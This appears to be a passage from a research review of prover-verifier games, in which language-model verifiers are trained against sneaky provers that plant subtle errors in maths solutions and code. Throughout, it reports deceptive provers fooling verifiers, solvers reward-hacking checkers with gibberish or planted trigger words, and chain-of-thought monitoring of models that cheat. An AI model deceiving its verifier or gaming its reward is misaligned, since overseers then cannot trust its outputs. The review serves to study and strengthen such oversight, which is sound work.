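Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 0.01% of randomly chosen faulty programs. A prover that could generate 50,000 faulty programs and predict the verifier's verdict on each would expect to find five that the verifier accepts. If the verifier always accepts those five, its worst-case loss is 1. Training to reduce the average loss does little to fix this, because such rare programs barely affect that average. The success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for deceptive provers are also averages over questions, so they do not show how well the verifier would do if the prover could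 pick the question.

No finite test can directly measure the worst case over all possible inputs. One of two ways around this that Hammond and Adam-Day discuss is to minimise the average loss and hope that the worst-case loss falls too. They prove that this works if the worst error in the training data is close to the worst error overall, and if minimising the average also nearly minimises the worst error on that data. Both conditions are more plausible when small changes to an input change the error only slightly, and when inputs nearly as bad as the worst one are not too rare. This approach seems poorly suited to code, since changing a few characters can make a correct program faulty.

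The other way is to add a third player that searches for the hardest true claim and the hardest false claim. If the search succeeds, the original two players have the same equilibria as in the worst-case game. This moves the difficulty to the new player, which must be able to produce any possible input. In their code-checking experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day used a cruder measure, the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

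### Why training may miss the equilibrium

To lead the game, the verifier has to take the prover's reaction into account when it adjusts its own parameters θ_v. Its gradient needs a second term:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_v}{d\theta_v} = \nabla_v\mathcal{L}_v - \nabla_{vp}\mathcal{L}_p\left(\nabla_p^2\mathcal{L}_p\right)^{-1}\nabla_p\mathcal{L}_v$$

The subscripts *v* and *p* mark derivatives with respect to the verifier's and the prover's parameters. The first term is the direct effect of changing the verifier. The second is the effect through the prover's reply, much like the 0.83 that reversed the direction of *a* on the erasure task when the prover led.

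The formula uses the inverse of ∇²_p𝓛_p, a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the prover. For a prover with a billion parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries. Hammond and Adam-Day call the required calculation intractable for large provers. LOLA, a method that takes less computation, replaces the inverse with a single number but may fail to converge. Even the full method reaches only an equilibrium near its starting point, and it requires the prover to learn much faster than the verifier.

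On the erasure task, Anil and colleagues instead updated the verifier more often than the prover, because they were looking for a Nash equilibrium, which takes less computation to find. Every equilibrium in which the verifier leads is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could find a Nash equilibrium and then attack the frozen verifier to check whether it was one of the good ones. On FindThePlus, they started with equal numbers of updates and gave the prover more, up to 15 at a time, when the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75%. This moved training closer to the order in which the verifier leads.

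Hammond and Adam-Day used simpler training methods in their own experiments than their theory recommends. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, they describe these equilibria as challenging to reach and say that training algorithms still need much progress.

With language models, researchers have so far alternated between training the prover and training the verifier. In each round, Kim and Lee train a fresh prover against the latest verifier, then train a fresh verifier on the outputs of all the provers so far. Each prover's outputs get twice the weight of the previous prover's, so with three provers the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. This keeps old tricks in the verifier's training data. But the verifier learns only from tricks aimed at earlier verifiers, whereas the leader in the theorem chooses its rule by anticipating the best reply to it.

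Kirchner and colleagues also alternate between training the verifier and training the prover, and acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. They aim instead for an approximate local equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by a small change to its parameters. A verifier at such an equilibrium can reject false claims from every prover similar to the one it trained with but still accept them from a very different one.

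## Training language-model verifiers against sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested adversarial training on language models in 2024. Their prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier judged written solutions to grade-school maths problems. In the main experiment, the verifier's pretraining (its initial training) used a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. The small verifier stood in for a human reader. The aim was *legibility*, meaning how easily a person or a weaker model can tell whether a solution is correct.

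### One round of training

The problems came from a public set of word problems with known answers and from about 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT wrote. After a random split, the verifier learned from one half and the prover from the other. Each round then followed the same steps:

1. Provers from earlier rounds write solutions to the verifier's problems. In round 0 the only prover is the starting model, lightly tuned on maths. Each prover contributes as many correct solutions as incorrect ones.
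2. A new verifier, starting from its original weights, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. The verifier stops learning, and a new prover, also starting from its original weights, trains against it by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the prompt gives the prover a helpful or a sneaky role at random. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. The new prover's solutions join the pool for the next round.

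Only the pool of solutions changes from round to round. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so nobody has to grade the reasoning.

The verifier gives a solution *z* to a problem *x* a score *V*(*x*, *z*), which can be any number. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^{+}) - V(x,z^{-})\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(x,z)^2\right]$$

where *z*⁺ is a correct solution, *z*⁻ is an incorrect solution to the same problem, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). If the correct solution scores one point higher, the first term is 0.31, and if the incorrect one does, it is 1.31. The second term keeps scores close to zero, because adding the same constant to every score would leave the first term unchanged. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but the accompanying text describes the loss given here.)

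The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem, all in the same role. Its reward for each solution depends on *V′*, the solution's score minus the batch average. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect.

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

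Suppose a batch has four solutions with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, which average 0.5. The table gives the rewards if the prover wrote the solutions in the helpful role and if it wrote them in the sneaky role.

| Solution | Score | *V′* | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3 | 2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| B, incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
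| D, incorrect | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets a higher reward for solution B, which is wrong but convincing, than for solution C, which is right but unconvincing. This violates an assumption of Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, that a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't. They kept this reward because a version that prioritized fitting the role trained less well.

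### How hard the verifiers became to fool

Within each round, the prover became more convincing in both roles. In the early rounds, the prover in its sneaky role eventually produced wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as the correct ones from its helpful role. Reaching that point took more training steps in each later round.

That trend alone is weak evidence of a better verifier, because the two roles share one set of weights and learning to be helpful could have slowed the sneaky role down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore froze the verifiers and trained separate provers only to fool them. They tried three rewards for these attackers: the main one, the one that put the role first, and one equal to the verifier's score, with no role. With the first two, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as highly,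 on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the third, an attack counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

Among verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, the one from round 0 failed, but those from round 1 onwards resisted all three attacks for the full 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks kept succeeding against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

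This is a frozen-verifier test like the one Anil and colleagues ran with a retrained prover, but on far larger models. It measures how many training steps an attack needs, not the verifier's false-acceptance rate. Because the criterion uses average scores, a prover that fooled the verifier on a minority of problems could still count as having failed. The tests also did not include the other attack from 2021, which optimised each message directly. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete and say there is no simple way to check a verifier against every sneaky prover of the same family.

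In another test, each round's verifier chose the solution it scored highest from an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions by that round's helpful prover. The verifier fails if it scores even one incorrect solution above all the correct ones, so the test gets harder as the number of solutions grows. Verifiers from later rounds chose a correct solution more often.

Kim and Lee saw the same trend with much smaller open models, a 7-billion-parameter prover from the Llama 2 family and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 verifier. Their sneaky model needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, even though it received the right answer in advance and so did not have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. They reported only two rounds, and the sneaky model again shared its weights with the faithful one.

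The errors that still fooled the verifier became subtler. An early sneaky solution added 45 and 90 to get 110. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution sets out every step properly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and raises each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. GPT-4 rated the validity of short portions of the sneaky solutions, and the average rating rose over the rounds while the rating of the worst portion stayed low.

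### What the human study measured

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that a small model could check were easier for people to check. They hired 75 contractors, gave them 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the starting model, and from a prover trained only to get the right answer. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, worked for at most four hours, and never learned which of their judgements were right. The researchers excluded four contractors from the analysis because their results were indistinguishable from guessing.

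The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as it went through more rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, although the prover had become much better at maths. By contrast, solutions from the prover trained only for right answers grew longer and later became largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them.

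The study supports the claim that this training kept solutions readable. It provides much weaker evidence on whether people can resist deception, because its incorrect solutions came from a prover in its helpful role. It also excluded about a third of the problems in each round, those for which a prover produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, so it left out the easiest and hardest problems.

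People judged sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over about a month. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but the share fell from round to round. Because the contractors always judged later rounds last, fatigue could have caused some or all of the decline, while practice could have hidden part of a real decline. The paper's abstract reports this decline alongside the main study's results without the warning, although it deserves far less weight than those results.

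### Checking code through conversation

Hammond and Adam-Day moved from maths to programs and let the verifier ask questions. They took Python challenges with human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of two solutions to each problem. The faulty program had to be valid Python but fail at least one test. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o then acted as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini acted as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its specification. Since the bugs were already in place, the prover could choose what to say about a program but not which program to defend.

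Both models learned by *expert iteration*, in which the models hold many conversations, the researchers keep the successful ones, and the models train on those before the next round. Hammond and Adam-Day ran eight rounds, each time restarting from the original models and using all the conversations so far. They compared several protocols with a verifier trained without a prover.

Every protocol modestly outperformed the lone verifier. The two best improved accuracy by about 11%. In one, the verifier questioned a single prover over several turns, and in the other it questioned two provers that could not communicate with each other. Most protocols also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, and the one with two provers reduced it most.

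It is less clear that the verifiers became harder to deceive. Hammond and Adam-Day credit the two best protocols with a lower false negative rate and a high true positive rate, but both mean only that the verifier accepted more of the correct programs. The lone verifier had erred mainly by rejecting too many programs, so at least part of the gain came from completeness. The provers in the test had also trained alongside the verifier, so the results do not show how it would do against a new prover.

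The lone verifier was cautious because of how it was trained. Expert iteration keeps only conversations that end in a correct verdict. Suppose half the programs are correct, and a verifier accepts 30% of those and 5% of the faulty ones. Only 24% of the programs in its next training set will then be correct. The set will also leave out the correct programs it wrongly rejected, so the verifier has little chance to learn that it rejects too much.

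Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy, "stabilised" expert iteration, replaces the verifier's verdict with the true answer in some conversations, less often as training goes on. This largely stopped the drift towards rejection. It also greatly raised the lone verifier's accuracy, while the other protocols' accuracy rose or fell only slightly. A good part of the original lead over the lone verifier therefore seems to have come from a training method that suited it badly. On the hardest programs, the remedy helped every protocol, especially debate, in which two provers argue for opposite verdicts.

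### The comparison that is missing

Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Hammond and Adam-Day trained a verifier with helpful provers alone, so neither repeated the direct comparison that Anil and colleagues made in 2021. Kirchner and colleagues compared their provers with one trained only for right answers, and Hammond and Adam-Day compared their protocols with a verifier that had no prover. Turan and colleagues made the direct comparison for image classifiers, but a network that selects concepts from a photograph has far fewer ways to mislead a verifier than a language model does.

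The closest thing to a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover is Kirchner and colleagues' round 0 verifier, which learned from the starting model's solutions before any sneaky prover existed. At a hundredth of the prover's compute, attackers could fool this verifier but not its successors. This is decent evidence that solutions written to deceive make good training data. It is little evidence about cooperative training, because the starting model had never been rewarded for helping the verifier, and the two had no chance to develop a private code.

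The missing arm would be simple to add by training without the sneaky role for the same number of rounds, then freezing the verifier and attacking it with the same three kinds of prover. Work since 2025 on training verifiers together with other models comes close to this in several ways, but the studies below do not settle the comparison.

### Later verifiers trained against a deceiver

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the sneaky prover to single steps of reasoning. A "sneaky generator" rewrites one correct step of a solution to make it wrong, and a critic judges the step. The generator and critic both start from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To check that the new step is harmful, another model finishes the solution several times from each version. The step counts as wrong only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the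 rewritten one. In each game between the generator and critic, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

One version of the generator fooled the starting critic in 32.5% of games but the critic from the next round in only 13.2%. This comparison is the later work's most direct measurement of resistance to deception, but it probably overstates the newer critic's improvement, because the generator had trained against the starting critic but not yet against the newer one.

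Chen and colleagues also tested the critics on human-labelled steps from three benchmarks. ProcessBench and PRM800K contain ordinary mathematical reasoning, while DeltaBench contains the much longer reasoning of models such as DeepSeek's R1. All figures in the table are percentages, and the share of wrong steps accepted is 100% minus the reported detection rate.

| Critic | ProcessBench: average score | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: wrong steps accepted | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: wrong steps accepted |
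|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 70.8 | 67.8 | 25.8 | 45.9 | 36.0 |
| After round 1 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 13.9 | 68.4 | 50.7 |
| After round 2 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 23.1 | 68.2 | 47.2 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the average scores, which rose on all three benchmarks, but the false-acceptance rates are less encouraging. On PRM800K, the rate nearly halved after round 1, then rose most of the way back to its starting value. On DeltaBench, the final critic accepted more wrong steps than the critic that had not been trained in the game. Its average score still rose, from 54.9% to 60.5%, because it rejected fewer correct steps.

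The generator and critic also have to be well matched. When Chen and colleagues generated the second round of data from games that the generator won only 13.2% of the time, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They reached the final score of 77.7% by pairing the same generator with the older, weaker critic.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, compared a verifier trained against a generator that tries to fool it with verifiers trained on fixed data. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution. The generator alters a correct step and earns +1 if the result is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the verifier's training data are correct steps, and the other half come from current and past generators, so that it doesn't forget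 how to catch earlier generators' errors.

They tested the verifier mainly by using it to guide other models through maths problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best verifier trained on fixed data, although the individual scores in their results table average to a gain of about 2.3. The verifier also agreed better with human labels on part of PRM800K. Both tests use mistakes that models make while trying to get the answer right. So the study gives some reason to think that training against an active deceiver improves a verifier more than training on a fixed collection of errors, but it doesn't show how the finished verifier would perform against a new deceiver.

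The verifier still often failed to catch solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced such errors. If so, the verifier had mainly learned to catch the kinds of errors it saw in training.

### Solvers and verifiers that train together

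A larger group of studies trains a verifier alongside a solver that is trained to answer correctly. *RL Tango* (2025) pairs two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and updates the solver three times for each update of the verifier. The verifier earns a reward when its verdict matches the known answer. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer and a smaller one for each step the verifier approves.

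This is close to cooperative training, but the solver earns the bonus for approved steps whether or not they are correct, so it has some reason to win approval for wrong ones. The researchers reduce the bonus's weight from 0.1 to 0.001 during training to limit this problem.

At first, the verifier learned to reject every solution, because the solver was nearly always wrong and rejecting was usually right. Weighting correct and incorrect solutions by the inverse square root of their frequency fixed this by making the rarer kind count more. If nine solutions in ten are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

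The resulting verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for an off-the-shelf Qwen model of the same size. The score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, and is not comparable with the ProcessBench figures from Chen and colleagues. In a smaller experiment, the models joined the last letters of the words in a list, a task that let the researchers check every step automatically. When they froze the solver, the verifier soon stopped improving, so training with a solver that keeps changing evidently helps. But neither test included a solver that was trying to mislead the verifier, so the claim that this verifier resists manipulation remains largely untested.

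Other studies test the verifier on the output of its own partner. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a verifier's error rate fell when the verifier trained with the solver and rose when the verifier stayed frozen while the solver improved. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a single model that learns to solve problems and to judge its own solutions against reference answers. Low error on a partner's output is useful in practice, but the cooperative verifiers of 2021 also did well with the provers they had trained with.

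A verifier that catches honest mistakes does not reliably catch deliberate deception. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports how often general-purpose models acting as judges accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of a solution. On average, OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 66.8% and Llama-3-70B reached 80.6%. Newer models may well do better, but the spread shows that a model's general ability does not guarantee that it will reject such answers.

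A solver can find such weaknesses without being given a sneaky role. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a solver was trained by reinforcement learning only to produce answers that a fine-tuned maths verifier would accept. It learned to output empty symbols and gibberish, which the verifier accepted, and the verifier became more vulnerable as training went on.

Some failures occur because the two sides' interests are too closely aligned. *$V_1$* (2026) describes an "empty solution loop" in a model that learns both to solve problems and to compare pairs of solutions. If the comparisons include pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the solver can start producing empty or trivially wrong answers, because these are the easiest to judge. The verdicts are then accurate but useless. As with the comma and the full stop in the product reviews, the solver makes the verifier's task easier without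 giving it any real evidence.

Dash and colleagues explain how sharing weights can make matters worse. A solver with a separate verifier can raise its reward only by producing answers that the verifier already scores highly. If one set of weights does both jobs, the model can also raise its reward by scoring its existing answers more generously, and nothing in the training favors better answers over more generous scores. Their model's accuracy fell 19 points in only 400 steps. But the model was never rewarded for grading accurately, whereas the verifiers in the 2021 cooperative experiments were, so this set-up is harsher than the missing comparison requires.

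Luo and colleagues studied a more similar case, in which agents learned to stop checking each other's work. An agent that was rewarded for accepting work without evidence did so again in the next round 98% of the time. Agents trained to demand the evidence rejected more often, so they were told they were wrong more than three times as often (164 times against 50), but they mostly kept demanding it.

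## Shortcuts, costs and blind spots of adversarial training

Adversarial training supplies the false claims that a cooperative prover never makes, but it can also give the verifier a new shortcut. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, one prover played both a helpful and a sneaky role, and most of the correct solutions came from the helpful role. If the two roles write differently, the verifier can learn to recognise which role wrote a solution instead of checking whether the solution is correct.

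### Recognising the author

Suppose the prover writes 100 solutions in each role, and 90 of the helpful ones and 5 of the sneaky ones are correct. A verifier that accepts everything in the helpful style and rejects everything in the sneaky style judges 185 of the 200 solutions correctly without doing any arithmetic. Kirchner and colleagues balance the correct and incorrect solutions, but this does not remove the style cue, because most correct solutions still come from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role.

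The cue can be obvious. In an example from Kim and Lee, the sneaky model, before training, began a wrong solution with a statement that it "leads to a different answer" and ended with a claim that it would convince the verifier. A verifier could reject that text without reading the calculations.

Kirchner and colleagues measured how different the two roles' solutions looked by training a very small classifier to guess the role from the text. They repeated this for every 400 steps of the prover's training. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pair of solutions, one from each role, in the right order. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the first round, the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the prover's training. In the last round, it stayed near 0.5 throughout. But with the alternative reward that puts the role first, the classifier could tell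 the roles apart in every round.

The difference probably comes from what the prover learns first under each reward. For example, a prover might write four solutions in the sneaky role, with verifier scores that average zero. The role-first reward equals the verifier's score if the solution fits the role, and −2 if it does not.

| Solution in the sneaky role | Verifier's score | Main reward | Role-first reward |
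|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Incorrect, convincing | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Under the role-first reward, a prover that switches from correct solutions to obviously wrong ones gains 1.5 of the 2.5 available points. Under the main reward, an obviously wrong solution earns no more than an unconvincing correct one, so the prover has to learn what raises the verifier's score, which is the same in both roles. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' observation that, with the role-first reward, the prover in the sneaky role quickly learned to give wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing. They suspect that each role settled early into its own style.

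The verifiers also improved less reliably with that reward. The number of steps the sneaky role needed to catch up with the helpful one fell between rounds 1 and 3, and rose again only from round 5. Tuning may explain some of this, since Kirchner and colleagues chose the mix of old and new solutions to suit the main reward.

The classifier's success proves that the cue was there, but not that the verifiers relied on it. Nobody tested this directly by giving them correct solutions in the sneaky style and incorrect ones in the helpful style. Some indirect evidence suggests that verifiers trained with the main reward learned more than authorship. When they had to pick the best of several solutions, all from the helpful role, style could not reveal which were correct, yet later verifiers still did better than earlier ones.

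Other verifiers do respond strongly to wording. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained against a verifier that scored its reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the model's solutions, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

### How large the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues found that training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. They had problems when it had less or more than that.

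When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. The prover's solution rambles about "useful notations", switches from years to dollars and arrives at 385. Presumably a verifier that cannot follow arithmetic cannot reward it, so the prover learns whatever else raises the score.

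When the verifier had as much compute as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds. The provers were accurate, but their solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. A verifier that strong may also need less spelled out in a solution. However, they tuned their settings with a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute, and they concede that other settings might have made training work at extreme compute ratios.

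The best ratio probably depends on the task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as verifiers without training them against a prover. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved steadily with the verifier's ability to solve problems. On easy problems that ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a threshold. A ratio that works for grade-school maths may therefore be wrong for harder problems.

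### Rewarding only persuasion

Kirchner and colleagues also tried dropping the roles and rewarding every solution with the verifier's score alone. They call this "iterative Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The prover ends up giving wrong answers without being told to, because exploiting the verifier's mistakes earns a higher score than solving the problem. They ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then added correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data.

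This made the verifiers somewhat harder to fool. The prover generally needed more steps in later rounds before its accuracy collapsed, and verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute benefited most. Resistance to attackers trained with the other two rewards rose only in some cases. People did not judge the solutions more accurately in later rounds, although that finding comes from the flawed pilot study, so there is no good evidence that this version makes solutions easier to check.

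A verifier that stays fixed cannot recover from this kind of training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to name the features behind a decision. One verifier rewarded it only for recall, and so did not penalize it for naming too many features. By the end of training, that verifier gave a score of 0.974, while an exact check gave 0.692. The model had simply started to name more features, 7.4 on average instead of 6.1.

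Whether a prover exploits a flaw also depends on how easily it can find the flaw by chance. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which researchers planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Training a verifier on a prover's exploits therefore repairs the flaws that this prover could find, but may leave others in place.

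### The legibility tax

All these methods produce less accurate provers than the simplest alternative, which is to leave out the verifier and reward the prover for correct answers. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a baseline this way. It became their most accurate prover, but its solutions came to work through each problem in several ways and were hard to check. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

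Adversarial training kept the solutions readable but raised accuracy only half as much as the baseline did. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at about 60% for adversarial training and 80% for the baseline, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The tax has several possible causes. The helpful role became less accurate towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky role. The main reward is also higher for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one. Kim and Lee suggest another cause, that the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The size of the tax also depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, but they say they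 know of no principled way to choose that point.

More recent evidence is mixed on whether better reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked two of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs and measured how well a second model could predict facts about the trained model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated, from its written reasoning. Prediction became easier early in training and did not get materially harder later. But noticing that a model intends to cheat is a different task from finding an error in a proof.

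Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, addressed the original question more directly. They gave weak models the opening portions of 12 stronger models' reasoning and measured how often the weak models could then reach the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, at 70%, ranked first. A trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness therefore seems common but not inevitable. The researchers also found that the reward models they tested barely rewarded this kind of helpfulness, so training with such rewards is unlikely to produce it.

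The word "legibility" can also mean something much weaker. The grading instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) define it as how well a person can follow the reasoning and exclude the quality of the reasoning, so a false proof can be perfectly legible. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on the legibility of their models' reasoning but define it differently. A good score in one of these reports does not necessarily mean a reader could catch a mistake.

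### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover into two models. They first train a *solver* only to get correct answers, then freeze it. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easier to check. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, whether or not it is right. In its sneaky role, it also sees the true answer and has to argue for a wrong one.

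The translator and the verifier maximise

$$R_T = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[r\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\,F\big) + r\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,W\big)\right]$$

$$R_V = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(v(x,\tau(s)),\,C\big) + \ell\big(v(x,\tau'(s,y)),\,1-W\big)\right]$$

- *s* is the solver's solution to the problem *x*, and *y* is the true answer.
- τ(*s*) is the faithful translation and τ′(*s*, *y*) is the sneaky one.
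- *v* is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1.
- *F* is 1 if the faithful translation keeps the solver's answer, and *C* is 1 if that answer is correct.
- *W* is 1 if the sneaky translation's answer is wrong.
- *r* is higher for any text that fits its role than for any text that doesn't. Among texts that fit, it rises with the verifier's score.
- ℓ is a loss that is zero only when the verifier's score matches the truth.

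The important change is *F*. In the original game, the helpful prover had to find the right answer and a checkable proof at the same time, whereas the translator only has to supply the proof.

Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts every correct translation, and the verifier gives a score of zero to every possible text with a wrong answer.

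The proof resembles the one for the original game, with two additions. The first is that if the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could raise its reward by changing it back. The second covers the case where the solver is wrong. Both translations then support a wrong answer, and the verifier has to reject both.

The theorem does not guarantee that translations are easy to check. A verifier that could solve every problem alone would meet all the conditions even if the translator copied the solver's text word for word. Only the verifier's limited ability can push the translator to write more clearly, and the theorem does not account for that limit.

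The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice also differs from the theory. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses more points for a more convincing translation, which should discourage it from defending errors. But scores are standardised within batches of four, so this penalty is at most 1.73 points, while any translation with a below-average score loses 2 points. The translator therefore still earns a higher reward for a moderately convincing defence of a wrong answer than for a weak one.

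They tested the method on grade-school maths, with Llama 2 as the solver and translator. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, close to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the problems, so accuracy barely fell. The translator's prompt made this easier by including the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it.

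The single prover achieved only about 27% of the solver's gain, compared with about half in the 2024 study. Kim and Lee departed from that study by using different models and another reinforcement-learning algorithm, giving the sneaky prover the true answer, and stopping after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their result confirms that the tax can occur in other setups, but it is weak evidence of how large the tax usually is.

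Whether the translations are easier to check is unclear. Kim and Lee did not test them on people, and one of their examples raises doubts. In that example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation calculates that 126 books were lent today, then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation also calculates 126 but gives that as the answer. Both texts show the same calculation, so a reader has to supply the missing step to know which is right. The faithful translation from before training was wordier, but it showed that 42 + 126 = 168.

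Separating the two jobs may have another advantage. Kirchner and colleagues, who had suggested a translator as future work, worried that training a model's reasoning to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, the solver's reasoning isn't trained to look good. But the translation may justify the answer in a way that has little to do with how the solver found it.

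Other researchers have tried to get checkable solutions without a sneaky prover. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, use existing models to rewrite a solution as a series of small changes, each justified by a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Other models then check each change separately. On 95 proofs with planted errors, this caught 94.7% of the errors, compared with 83.2% when a model judged the whole proof at once. Most of the improvement came from unstated assumptions, where the detection rate rose from 62.5% to 90.6%. Arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems were no easier to catch. The method can also miss a misreading of the problem, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least". Nobody trained a prover against these checkers, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable the checkers would be if someone did.

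*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with a second model that rewards outputs resembling human examples. In three domains, the method matched the accuracy gains of training for correctness alone and reduced reward hacking. However, outputs that resemble human work may still be hard to check, and the method needs human examples.

### Training still needs known answers

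Every method above that trains a prover and verifier on maths relies on a program that compares final answers with known ones. This limits training to problems with known answers. It also means that a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer counts as correct, so training rewards the verifier for accepting it.

Automatic comparison works less well outside maths. The rule-based programs in *Checking the Checkers* recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers to maths problems, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. A verifier trained on these programs' science labels would learn to reject many correct answers.

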